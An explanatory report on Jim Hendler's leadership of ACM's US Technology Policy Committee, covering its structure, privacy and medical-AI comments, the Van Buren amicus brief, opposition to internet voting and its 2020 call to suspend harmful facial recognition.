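# Jim Hendler's leadership of the ACM US Technology Policy Committee

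## What is the committee, how does it work, and how did Hendler come to lead it?

James Hendler, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, chaired the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) from July 2018 through June 2021. The committee's volunteers, mostly computer scientists, give US policymakers technical advice on computing through briefings, testimony, written comments and reports. Under Hendler, the committee's work included a brief to the Supreme Court on computer crime law and a 2020 call to suspend harmful uses of facial recognition, which is software that identifies people or verifies their identity from images of their faces.

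ACM is an international society of computing professionals. It runs conferences, publishes research and gives the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. In September 2019 it had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries, according to an ACM press release that Clarkson University reprinted in *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019). By July 2026 it had 110,000 members, according to Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO*.

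USTPC is a committee of volunteers and does not claim to speak for all of ACM. When ACM (2016) announced a new chair for the committee, it added that the committee's statements "do not necessarily represent the views of the Association". A later chair, Larry Medsker (2024), made the same reservation in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee*. Hendler's term falls between those two dates, and there is no sign that ACM dropped the rule during it. A USTPC statement from his term is therefore the committee's position, and not necessarily the view of ACM or of Hendler himself.

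### From USACM to USTPC

Barbara Simons, a computer scientist then working at IBM, founded the committee in 1993, some years before she became ACM's president. It used the short name USACM for its first 25 years, and by 2016 its full name was the ACM US Public Policy Council. The oldest letter in ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Document Archive* is dated November 3, 1993, and concerns a privacy commission. A report on US cryptography policy followed in June 1994.

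For most of that time, the committee focused on issues other than AI. The archive holds 25 letters on electronic voting from 2001 to 2015, to recipients including the governor of Washington and members of the federal Election Assistance Commission. Nearly as many documents concern intellectual property, mostly digital copyright. The first title in the archive to mention algorithms is that of USACM's January 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability.

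USACM had only recently laid the groundwork for that statement. In July 2016 it had about 100 members, and ACM had just appointed Stuart Shapiro, a privacy engineer at the MITRE Corporation, to chair it. Every member sat on at least one of seven committees, which covered privacy, security, intellectual property, law, accessibility, digital governance and voting. In June, USACM had added three working groups on newer subjects: the Internet of Things, big data, and AI with algorithmic accountability (who answers for decisions that software makes).

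The committee took its new name two years later. On July 15, 2018, ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) told its members in a post, *ACM Code of Ethics and USACM's New Name*, that USACM was now the ACM US Technology Policy Committee and that Hendler had succeeded Shapiro as chair. The committee's stated purpose was still to inform Congress, the administration and the courts about developments in computing. ACM now files USACM's papers, back to 1993, under the new name, which can confuse readers looking for the early work.

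Hendler's appointment was also part of a wider reorganisation. ACM SIGAI described him as chairing the committee "under the new ACM Technology Policy Council", but ACM did not announce the council until September 20, 2019, more than a year into his term. The council coordinates ACM's policy work worldwide, and both USTPC and its European counterpart report to it. Its first ten members included Hendler, the chair of the European committee and Vinton Cerf of Google. Lorraine Kisselburgh of Purdue University led it. One of the council's first projects was a series of short bulletins, now called TechBriefs, meant to inform policymakers without advocating a specific policy.

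### Hendler's appointment and term

Hendler is known for his research on AI and the semantic web, an effort to publish data on the web in forms that software can interpret and combine. He set out the idea with Tim Berners-Lee and Ora Lassila in a 2001 article in *Scientific American*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, provided some of the early money for the field. Hendler had been chief scientist of DARPA's Information Systems Office, and his projects at the agency included the DARPA Agent Markup Language, a language for describing web content to software agents.

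In 2010, the government also selected him as an "Internet Web Expert" to advise on Data.gov, the federal site for open data, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *James Hendler Named Chair of ACM Technology Policy Council* (2021). So by 2018 he had experience with federal technology work as both an agency official and an academic consultant.

Hendler had already served USACM as an at-large representative and as a committee chair, which at the time probably meant the head of one of its subject groups. ACM SIGAI welcomed his appointment, pointing to his professorship and his long activity in USACM. It did not cite a deliberate turn towards AI as a reason for the choice, although Hendler was an AI researcher and USACM had formed its first AI group two years earlier.

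Hendler's term as USTPC chair ended on July 1, 2021. According to an August 2021 copy of ACM's *Public Policy* web page, Jeremy Epstein became chair that day and Hendler became chair of the Technology Policy Council. A copy of the committee's own page from the same month still lists Hendler as chair, probably because nobody had updated it. ACM's directory of boards and committees, as it stood on the day of that copy, lists Epstein as chair and Hendler as immediate past chair, although its entry for the European committee is out of date and still lists Hendler as US chair and Kisselburgh as head of the council.

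Epstein was also an insider. He was lead program officer for the National Science Foundation's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program and had been vice chair of USACM. Under Hendler, he co-chaired the voting subcommittee with Simons.

### Structure in Hendler's time

By early 2021 the committee had more than 130 members. ACM said the committee did its substantive work "largely through standing Subcommittees of dedicated volunteers and in coalition with other organizations". The eight subcommittees were the seven subject committees from 2016 and the former AI working group, which had become a full subcommittee. The chairs below are from early 2021. The subcommittees' responsibilities come from Medsker's report for fiscal 2024, when the same eight were still active.

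| Subcommittee | Chair or co-chairs, early 2021 | Remit, as of fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Harry Hochheiser | Usable and accessible technology |
| AI & Algorithms | Jeanna Matthews, Jonathan Smith | Early identification of the policy implications of AI research |
| Digital Governance | Daniel Weitzner | Government online operations; development of the Internet |
| Intellectual Property | Paul Hyland | Patent and copyright policy |
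| Law | Andrew Grosso | Legal developments that affect computing policy |
| Privacy | Brian Dean | Issues where privacy and technology meet |
| Security | Patrick Traynor | Security of computing and of the infrastructure that relies on it |
| Voting | Jeremy Epstein, Barbara Simons | Secure, accessible and verifiable public elections |

Several of these people had experience outside computer science departments. Grosso was a former federal prosecutor, and Weitzner was the founding director of MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative. Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, became a member-at-large of the committee in 2018 and took over the AI group in 2019, according to her ACM service record.

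Besides the subcommittee chairs, an ACM list from about mid-2020 shows two vice chairs under Hendler, Epstein and Alec Yasinsac, a computer scientist at the University of South Alabama. It also names six other people, evidently the members-at-large, including Matthews and the writer Cory Doctorow. By early 2021 there was only one vice chair, Yasinsac, and one member-at-large, Simson Garfinkel. Five former chairs stayed in the leadership throughout, as did several ACM officers who sat ex officio (by virtue of their jobs). ACM's chief executive and its director of global policy, Adam Eisgrau, are listed in both years.

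The committee worked with other organizations on joint reports, shared statements of principle, letters to policymakers and legal briefs. ACM named more than a dozen regular partners. Some were scientific bodies, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Computing Research Association. Others worked on privacy, like the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Future of Privacy Forum. At least five worked on elections: the Brennan Center for Justice, Common Cause, Free Speech for People, the National Election Defense Coalition and Verified Voting, where Simons had been on the board since 2008. Voting had been one of the committee's largest subjects since the early 2000s, and many of its partners still worked on it under Hendler, an AI researcher.

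Reported membership grew from about 100 in 2016 to more than 130 in early 2021 and around 200 in mid-2024, but these totals may not all include the same kinds of members. In 2016 ACM called the members a "select group", while under the 2025 rules any ACM member in good standing can join a subcommittee as a non-voting general member if the USTPC chair agrees after consulting the head of that subcommittee.

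### From draft to approval

ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), dated January 9, gives the clearest account of how the committee adopts a position. Under those rules, a five-person Executive Committee oversees the work: the chair, the vice chair, the immediate past chair and two members-at-large. They choose the priority issues in consultation with the rest of USTPC. They can also create or disband subcommittees, and they look for experts to join them.

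A subcommittee drafts each statement of principles, letter, policy brief or response to a government consultation. The full USTPC then reviews the draft and comments on it, and the Executive Committee and ACM's management give final approval. Management's role is slightly at odds with the rule that positions are the committee's own. Under the 2025 procedures, ACM's managers can stop a document, but their approval does not make it an ACM position.

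The chair's formal power is mostly over people. The chair appoints the heads of the subcommittees, picks the members-at-large with the vice chair, and admits general members. The chair shares authority over the text of a document with four others, and the document must also satisfy ACM's management.

It is uncertain how much of this applied to Hendler, because the arrangements changed more than once. In 2016, a statement began in one of USACM's committees and then needed approval from the full Council, which was the whole membership. In fiscal 2024 (July 2023 to June 2024), Medsker described formal positions as the decision of "a small executive group and larger Secretariat". The executive group had seven members, including Hendler. The Secretariat had 19: the chair and seven past chairs as permanent members, ten subcommittee chairs and co-chairs, and one member-at-large. By 2025, the final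 say within the committee had passed from the Secretariat to five people.

Hendler's term lies somewhere along that path, but it is unknown who gave final approval to USTPC documents between 2018 and 2021, or whether ACM's management could veto them. The committee had written Operating Procedures in his time, with separate rules for writing and joining amicus briefs ("friend of the court" filings by someone who is not a party to the case). The February 2021 version would settle this for at least the last months of his term, but it is not openly available.

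The leadership list of early 2021 has the same main kinds of members as the later Secretariat (former chairs, subcommittee chairs and a member-at-large), so a similar body may already have existed, though the list does not prove that it voted on documents. Under the 2025 rules, ACM's president appoints the chair in odd-numbered years for a two-year term, renewable once. Every chair since 2021 has fit the odd-year schedule, but Hendler took office in an even-numbered year, as Shapiro had in 2016, and stayed for three years. At least that part of the 2025 rules therefore does not describe how Hendler's term began.

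The committee's day-to-day work is better documented for the period after Hendler led it than for his own tenure. In fiscal 2024 it met online about once a quarter and did the rest of its work on email lists, one for all members and one for each subcommittee. It aimed for consensus positions, and its remit excluded education and workforce issues.

### Leadership since 2021

After handing over to Epstein, Hendler chaired ACM's Technology Policy Council, to which USTPC belongs, and stayed in USTPC's leadership as immediate past chair. By 2024 he no longer chaired the council; according to ACM's records, Virginia Dignum held the post that year. She and Matthews are the council's co-chairs for 2025 to 2026.

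Epstein chaired USTPC until 2023. Medsker, a physicist and AI researcher at George Washington University and the University of Vermont, then took over, with the cybersecurity consultant Jody Westby as vice chair. ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023) announced two-year terms for both. Much of the leadership below the chair has stayed the same. The October 2025 version of ACM's *Subcommittees and Chairs* lists Hyland, Grosso and Dean as chairs of the subcommittees they led under Hendler, on intellectual property, law and privacy.

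Medsker is the most recent chair on record. His ACM listing shows that he chaired the committee until 2025, when the rules called for a new appointment, and that he was also on the Executive Committee that year. ACM has not clearly identified the committee's 2026 chair.

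## What did the committee tell agencies, Congress and the courts under Hendler?

Most of the committee's known submissions under Hendler concerned privacy, voting and computer crime law. It asked the Commerce Department for stronger privacy protections, urged the Supreme Court to read an anti-hacking law narrowly and warned state officials against internet voting. On AI, it commented to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about medical software and, in a 2020 statement, called for a suspension of harmful uses of facial recognition. Almost no record exists of its dealings with Congress in those years.

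### Privacy comments to the Commerce Department

In September 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how the administration should approach consumer privacy. Hendler signed the committee's reply, *Comments on "Developing the Administration's Approach to Consumer Privacy"* (2018), on November 8. The reply made nine recommendations, including that companies collect only the data they need to provide a service and keep an auditable list of the third parties that receive each person's data. The committee also wanted research into automated "privacy agents", software that would infer a user's preferences and choose sensible default settings.

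The committee had settled nearly all of this before Hendler took over. The nine headings closely match those of a statement it sent to a Senate subcommittee on July 2, 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. When ACM (2018) announced that statement, it named Stuart Shapiro as the committee's chair and Lorraine Kisselburgh as the statement's lead author.

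The committee next sent comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, which was preparing a framework to help organizations manage privacy risks. Hendler again signed for the committee, but *Comments on "Developing a Privacy Framework"* (2019) lists four other people as principal authors: Kisselburgh, Shapiro, Brian Dean and Arnon Rosenthal.

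Much of the committee's argument was about incentives. Development teams work under market pressure, so they build features first and often deal with privacy late or incompletely. Companies also profit from selling data, and the committee doubted that they would change without outside pressure, such as regulation, an independent data protection authority or sustained consumer protest. It asked NIST to define protected personal data, publish standard measures of privacy protection and support deadlines for reporting breaches, with penalties for companies that miss them. It also told NIST that guidance alone would not be enough and that the country needed privacy requirements in statute. The committee mentioned AI in one sentence, warning that the large datasets behind machine learning create a risk of serious privacy breaches.

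### Medical software that changes after approval

The FDA's question was more directly about AI. A regulator normally reviews evidence about the version of a product that patients will get. But a machine learning model can keep learning from new data after it goes on sale.

A program that flags possible tumors on scans might retrain itself on images from the hospitals that use it. It could become more accurate overall, or less accurate for patients who rarely appear in the new images. Either way, the FDA's evidence would describe a version that doctors no longer use. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by "locking" the model so that it does not change with use, but then patients lose the improvements. Reviewing every update would protect patients, but it could be very slow for a model that updates often.

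In April 2019, the FDA set out a possible compromise in a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*. According to JD Supra, the agency would let algorithms change through real-world learning as long as they kept meeting its standards for safety and effectiveness.

USTPC submitted comments on the paper. According to ACM, the FDA wanted guidance on how to modify its testing and continuing evaluation of such software. ACM's notice does not include the committee's recommendations, so it is unclear whether USTPC supported the FDA's approach. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), one of the committee's regular partners, praised the FDA for developing the framework and suggested refinements.

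The FDA later published a five-step action plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Software as a Medical Device*, it called the plan "a direct response to stakeholder feedback" on the 2019 paper. Draft guidance followed in April 2023. Under the draft, according to the American College of Radiology (2023), a manufacturer tells the FDA in its marketing submission which changes it plans to make to its model. If the FDA accepts those changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new submission each time. However, the FDA credited stakeholders in general, and nothing links a particular part of its policy to USTPC.

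### NIST's requests on AI

The committee apparently did not answer NIST's 2019 request for views on federal involvement in AI standards. *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists responses dated from May 1 to June 17, but none from ACM or USTPC. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI replied, as did several of USTPC's partners, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Partnership on AI. The committee's absence is surprising, given Hendler's field and its existing AI group, and there is no public explanation for it.

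USTPC did respond to a later NIST request, on a framework for managing AI risks, but only after Jeremy Epstein had replaced Hendler as chair. Its *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) are dated August 19, 2021, seven weeks after the change. The response is brief and mainly refers NIST to ACM's code of ethics and to the 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability. One of that statement's seven principles is that institutions should answer for decisions made by their algorithms even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms work.

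### Van Buren v. United States

The committee made a much more detailed argument to the Supreme Court. In 2020 the Court was reviewing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, for the first time. The CFAA applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding "authorized access". Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work.

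The case depended largely on the meaning of the word "so". Under the CFAA, people exceed authorized access if they use their access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" included the circumstances of the search, and that Van Buren therefore broke the law by searching for an improper purpose. Van Buren argued that "so" referred only to the use of a computer that a person is allowed to access. On his reading, a user who is allowed to open a file does not violate the CFAA by opening it for a bad reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's reading would have made liability depend on a wide range of restrictions, including websites' terms of service.

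USTPC filed its *Brief for Amicus Curiae United States Technology Policy Committee of the ACM* (2020) on July 8, supporting neither party. Andrew Grosso, who chaired the law subcommittee, was the lead lawyer. He had earlier co-written MIT's report on the prosecution of Aaron Swartz, a programmer whom the government had charged under the CFAA. The brief lists 31 committee members as supporters, starting with Hendler.

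Its technical argument starts with what happens when someone opens a web page:

1. The owner puts the page on a server.
2. A visitor's browser asks the server for a copy.
3. The server, following its owner's instructions, decides what to release and sends it.
4. The visitor's computer rebuilds the page from that copy.

The committee concluded that an owner who posts a page without a password or similar barrier has authorized everyone to copy it. The visitor's purpose does not affect this authorization, and the relevant section of the CFAA does not mention purpose. The committee argued that, for the same reason, it should not matter whether a person reads the page or a program collects it automatically, which is known as scraping.

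The committee also argued that the CFAA should be read narrowly in both criminal and civil cases, because it carries both kinds of penalties and courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. It added that if breaking a website's terms of service were a federal crime, companies could in effect write criminal law by changing their terms, although the Constitution leaves that job to Congress.

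To show what researchers could lose, the committee described 20 studies that relied on scraping. One was an online dashboard that tracked COVID-19 cases. Another covered 11,000 shopping websites and found deceptive design practices on 183 of them. A third used search results for 855,000 job candidates to look for gender bias in résumé search engines. Companies that didn't want outsiders to do such studies could have threatened the researchers with legal action under a broad reading of the CFAA.

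The committee said other laws, including those on wire fraud, trade secrets and copyright, already cover many of the abuses that a narrow reading would leave out. Another part of the CFAA covers people who deliberately damage a computer. Exceeding authorized access would still be an offense, for instance when an employee with a valid account hacks into a closed part of the system.

The committee wanted the Court to adopt a "bright line" rule that "publicly disclosed information is publicly available." This rule went well beyond Van Buren's case, because he had searched a restricted police database. The argument about purpose did apply directly to his case.

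The Court ruled for Van Buren on June 3, 2021, in the last month of Hendler's term. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the 6–3 majority and Justice Clarence Thomas for the dissenters, according to the Court's docket for *No. 19-783*. Barrett described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", SCOTUSblog reported, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. Van Buren could enter the database, so his motive did not make the search a violation.

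In the ruling, Barrett did not decide whether only technical limits count as gates, as the ABA Journal explained in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. That left room for later disputes over written restrictions, such as terms of service, which the committee had wanted the Court to rule out for public data.

Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute called the brief "successful" a month after the ruling. That is fair in the sense that the Court rejected the purpose-based reading the committee had opposed. But Rensselaer did not point to any part of the opinion that relied on the brief, and the outcome alone does not show that the brief influenced the Court. The ABA Journal identified the work of Orin Kerr, a law professor who had filed his own brief, as a source for some of Barrett's reasoning. She cited his work five times.

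### Internet voting

The committee began campaigning against internet voting before the pandemic. According to ACM, it supported a joint report in October 2018 on the risks of voting by email and over the internet, and in November 2019 it joined an amicus brief in a federal appeal over voting in Shelby County, Tennessee. COVID-19 made the issue urgent because some officials were considering online voting to keep people out of crowded polling places.

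On April 9, 2020, Fernandez and Hendler (2020) and representatives of six other organizations wrote to governors and state election directors, asking them not to allow any internet or app-based voting and to consider expanding voting by mail and early voting instead. Michael Fernandez ran a center at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that supplies scientific evidence to policymakers, and the center prepared the detailed letter attached to theirs.

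Their main technical point was that officials could not properly check the result of an online election. Malware on a voter's phone might change a vote before it reached the server. With paper ballots, officials can compare the electronic count with a record that voters have seen. Internet voting leaves no meaningful record like this, so a successful attack could go unnoticed.

The signers gave the example of Voatz, a voting app that had already been used in federal elections. MIT researchers had easily bypassed its malware detection and found that someone who intercepted a ballot on its way to the server could work out the voter's choices. Voatz disputed the results, but a security firm it hired confirmed them, reporting 79 problems and rating a third of them as highly severe. The signers also rejected blockchains (shared digital records that are hard to alter) as a solution, because they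 do not protect a vote on an infected phone and they give attackers more targets.

Hendler signed the cover letter as USTPC chair. The attached letter originally listed him by his Rensselaer job, but a longer list of signatures in Verified Voting's *Letter to Governors and Secretaries of State on the insecurity of online voting* (2020) marks him as signing for the committee. He and Fernandez made the same case four days later in a *Roll Call* op-ed, *Internet voting is not the solution to the coronavirus election challenge* (2020), with a note that Hendler's views were those of USTPC.

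In their op-ed, Fernandez and Hendler wrote that internet voting was not secure and would not be "in the foreseeable future. Period." They relied heavily on their best source, a 2018 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The National Academies also opposed returning ballots online, but less bluntly, leaving open the possibility of internet voting later if developers could provide very strong guarantees of security and verifiability. Both positions led to the same advice for November 2020.

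It is not known whether the letter changed any state's plans. A month later, four federal agencies issued guidance on the risks of delivering and returning ballots electronically, but the timing does not show that the letter prompted it. Computer scientists were still making the same case in 2026. Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026) reports serious flaws in VoteSecure, open-source voting software announced in November 2025. It also reports that systems that let voters check their own votes have no reliable way to resolve a dispute when a voter reports an error.

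### Public events

Hendler returned to the subject on February 11, 2021, when he moderated a USTPC webinar called "Technology & Trust: Voting in the Electronic Age". The panel included committee members Grosso, Barbara Simons and Douglas Jones, a University of Iowa computer scientist who had written a book on voting machines with Simons. The fourth panelist, Edgardo Cortés, had been Virginia's first commissioner of elections.

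The committee scheduled two more events for June, Hendler's last month as chair. One was a half-day online conference on deepfakes and disinformation on June 2, which ACM announced jointly with the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation and the Online News Association. The other was a June 9 webinar on major hacks and the government's response, with former USTPC chair Eugene Spafford as moderator. The committee also advised people outside government, publishing eight security and privacy principles for virtual meetings in 2020 for the designers, hosts and users of conferencing platforms.

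### Congress

No testimony by Hendler as chair has come to light, nor has any committee letter to Congress from his term. The two closest examples came just before his term. In April 2018 the committee, then called USACM, wrote to leading members of two Senate committees ahead of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony about Facebook, as the Computing Research Association reported in *In Advance of Facebook Testimony, ACM's US Public Policy Committee Raises Issues* (2018). The second example is the July 2 privacy statement, which named Shapiro as chair.

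Even so, the committee may have had contact with Congress under Hendler. ACM's archive of older policy documents includes many letters and statements to Congress, but it ends before his term. In early 2021, ACM still described the committee as regularly informing Congress and presenting findings at policy briefings. Private briefings often leave no public record.

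## Why did the committee call for a suspension of facial recognition, and what followed?

On June 30, 2020, USTPC called for an immediate suspension of facial recognition wherever its use could foreseeably harm people's rights. The committee's main reason was bias, because the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others, and someone could lose a job or their freedom because of a mistake. Congress has not passed a suspension. Facial recognition is now far more accurate, but its accuracy still differs greatly between groups, and US police have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false matches.

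### What the committee asked for

The committee wanted companies and governments to stop using facial recognition in circumstances "known or reasonably foreseeable to be prejudicial to established human and legal rights", according to a bulletin from ACM (2020). The call applied to both current and future uses. It would clearly cover a police search that could lead to the wrong person's arrest, but not a phone that unlocks for its owner. The bulletin doesn't list harmful uses, so less clear cases depended largely on what counted as foreseeable harm.

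Five days before the committee called for a suspension, four Democrats in Congress had introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. According to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), the bill would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology, with no time limit, and made some police grants depend on similar state and local bans. Boston's mayor had just signed a ban on the use of facial recognition by city agencies, but according to Biometric Update's *ACM's U.S. Policy Committee pushes for facial recognition suspension*, city police could still use facial recognition evidence about a particular crime if the request for it came from outside the city government.

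Both measures covered most government use of facial recognition. The suspension the committee called for also covered private companies, but only where the technology threatened people's rights.

USTPC concluded that facial recognition "too often produces results demonstrating clear bias" by ethnicity, race, gender and other characteristics. It called this bias "scientifically and socially unacceptable", according to AIhub's *ACM statement on facial recognition technology* (2020), and warned of serious injury to people in some of the most vulnerable groups. It also found that governments and companies had adopted the technology before the necessary rules were in place.

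The committee proposed principles in five areas as a basis for future standards and regulations. Its recommendations included:

- Accuracy: before a system influences decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights, its users must fully understand its biases and errors. Anyone who reports error rates must break them down by sex, race and other relevant features.
- Transparency: the public should get notice before a system goes live and while it is running, with a description of the training data and details about the algorithm.
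- Governance: no system should go into use before there are policies on how to use it and how to manage the data it collects.
- Risk management: no one should supply or deploy a system without sufficiently removing or remedying its material risks to vulnerable groups and to society.
- Accountability: an organization that deploys a system must be fully answerable in law for the harm that results.

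The committee would have had little reason to set these conditions for using facial recognition if it had wanted to abolish the technology. Hendler, the committee's chair, said in ACM's bulletin that the technology had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was not yet "reliably unbiased enough" for cases where people's lives, livelihoods or liberty were at stake. He wanted a pause until it was under proper controls.

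### Hendler's account of the decision

Hendler gave a fuller explanation in September 2021, two months after his term ended, in an article he wrote in his own name for The Conversation. The Next Web also published it, as *Federal agencies are rapidly increasing their use of facial recognition* (2021).

His argument started with the consequences of a mistake. If a phone doesn't recognize its owner, the owner types in a passcode, but a person misidentified by a police system could go to jail. For uses like policing, he thought the most important requirement was to know how accurate the system was.

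Hendler cited a NIST evaluation in which most of the systems tested showed clear differences between ethnic groups. He also mentioned a study, probably the influential 2018 paper *Gender Shades*, that found better accuracy for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. But *Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that identifies people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The NIST evaluation therefore supports the committee's position much better.

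Hendler also explained what would lead the committee to withdraw its call. His model was fingerprint and DNA matching, which had to pass formal evaluations before police could rely on them. Facial recognition would need to meet similar standards, and researchers and regulators would need to understand how conditions such as lighting, weather and camera angle affect it. He also wanted public notice, clear liability and limits on collecting people's photos. His example of the problem was Clearview AI, which had gathered photos from across the internet without telling the people in them. He did not say how accurate or even-handed a system would have to be.

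He described the call more loosely than the committee had worded it, writing that USTPC had sought a halt to "virtually all government use" and referring to "this ban". The first phrase leaves out private companies, and both suggest a wider halt to government use than the committee had asked for.

The essay opened with an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programs for Congress. In GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), 18 of 24 agencies reported using the technology in fiscal 2020, and ten planned to expand its use by fiscal 2023. Many of these uses were harmless by Hendler's standard. Sixteen agencies used facial recognition for digital access or cybersecurity, and 14 of them let staff unlock work phones with it. Six used it to find leads in criminal investigations, and five for physical security, such as watching for people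 on a list. These last two uses are much closer to what the committee was worried about.

The audit is also weak evidence about the effect of the committee's call, because fiscal 2020 ended only three months later. The plans to expand are stronger evidence, but they too include both risky and harmless uses.

### Why small error rates matter in a large database

Facial recognition software reduces each face to a set of numbers and scores how similar two faces are. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. NIST explained in its 2019 study of demographic differences that the software can falsely match photos of two different people or miss a match between two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed ones.

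Unlocking a phone takes a single comparison. In a police search, the software may compare one photo with every face in a database, so a rare error has many chances to occur. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the basis for a simple estimate:

expected false matches per search ≈ false match rate × number of faces in the database

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that police search a database of one million people:

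| Threshold | False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per search | Missed matches in 1,000 searches for people in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 50 |

At the low threshold, the software is wrong in only 0.001% of comparisons, but a typical search still turns up ten wrong people. If the suspect isn't in the database, every match is wrong. The high threshold cuts false matches to about one in every ten searches, but the police miss five times as many of the people they are looking for.

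Bias makes this worse. Suppose 300,000 people in the same database belong to a group with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, while the rate for the other 700,000 is still 1 in 100,000. If we ignore matches between the groups, a search for someone in the smaller group would produce about 30 false matches, compared with seven for someone in the larger group.

The estimate does not work for every product, because some search algorithms do more than run many separate comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that these algorithms need their own tests.

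### The case against a halt

Opponents of a ban had made their case nine months before the committee's call, in ITIF's *Coalition Letter to Congress* (2019). ITIF counted 39 signers, including police groups, trade associations and companies that sell facial recognition, such as NEC and Rank One Computing. The sellers had a commercial interest, but the letter's arguments deserve an answer.

The signers said that police were already using the technology to identify people involved in crimes, find missing children and fight sex trafficking. They added that the best systems were significantly better than humans at recognizing faces. They thought a ban would make policing harder and less safe, and instead proposed wider testing, performance standards, guidance for police and more training.

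Much of this is compatible with the committee's principles. The main disagreement was about timing. The signers wanted police to keep adopting and testing the technology while experts worked out the safeguards, whereas the committee wanted the safeguards first wherever people's rights were at risk. A suspension would also prevent some searches that would have found a missing child or a dangerous suspect, a drawback that the committee's published summary does not weigh.

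The comparison with humans is sound but incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists cites research suggesting that current systems recognize faces better than a typical person does, and that adding a less accurate human reviewer can make the combined result worse. However, no detective compares a suspect with a million strangers. A search at that scale creates false leads that would not otherwise exist, even if the software is better than a person at each comparison.

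The dispute resumed in February 2022, when ACM published a TechBrief on facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy*, the brief advised readers to consider these systems "biased absent evidence to the contrary". This advice puts the burden of proof on the people who make and use the systems.

The brief also claimed that companies and governments had increasingly decided that the only responsible course was not to use facial recognition at all. Biometric Update pointed out that the brief also described growing government use and a growing market, without explaining the contradiction. The claim was an odd fit for a series meant to inform policymakers without advocating policy, and it went further than USTPC had in 2020.

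The Security Industry Association, which had signed the 2019 letter, wrote to congressional leaders around the same time. It argued that organizations could avoid biased algorithms by consulting NIST's test results. It also supported a clear purpose for each use, timely deletion of data, protection of constitutional rights, and the choice to opt in or out where public safety was not involved.

### Accuracy and bias since 2020

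Facial recognition has improved a great deal in NIST's tests. From 2020 to 2025, error rates fell by a factor of three for comparisons of two good photos and by a factor of five for mugshot searches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. With a database of 1.6 million mugshots, the best system produced a false match in about one search in 300 and missed about one correct match in 2,000. Both figures are much better than those in the illustration above.

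In *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, Grother (2026) was even more positive about searches under good conditions. He said that a leading algorithm will always find the right person if the database has a recent enough photo of them and the search image is clear and unaltered, barring problems such as twins and demographic differences. He also showed that very low-resolution images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. This is a problem for police, who often have only a poor image from a security camera.

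The evidence on bias is less encouraging. Among the ten best systems in NIST's March 2025 results, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Grother showed a similar pattern in an algorithm from Innovatrics, another signer of the 2019 letter. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, its false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

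The exact ratios are uncertain because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and photos from different countries may also differ in camera, lighting or labeling errors. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice was closer to a factor of 1.5. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* likewise reports that top-ranked algorithms now show very low differences between groups. That fits NIST's results on missed matches, where the gaps are fairly small, better than its results on false matches, which are the errors that lead to innocent people being arrested.

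The Federation's researchers looked at eight companies that had submitted several versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One had reduced all three gaps the researchers measured, by region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. This suggests that companies can reduce bias, but that higher overall accuracy does not automatically remove it.

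Tests on good photos also leave out much of what Hendler wanted researchers to understand. Nobody can measure bias well in the conditions that matter most to police, because no large collections of poor surveillance images have reliable identities and demographic labels. A study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security did find a gap in certain realistic scenarios, where some systems built on older methods detected 99.7% of lighter-skinned people's faces but only about 76% of darker-skinned people's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

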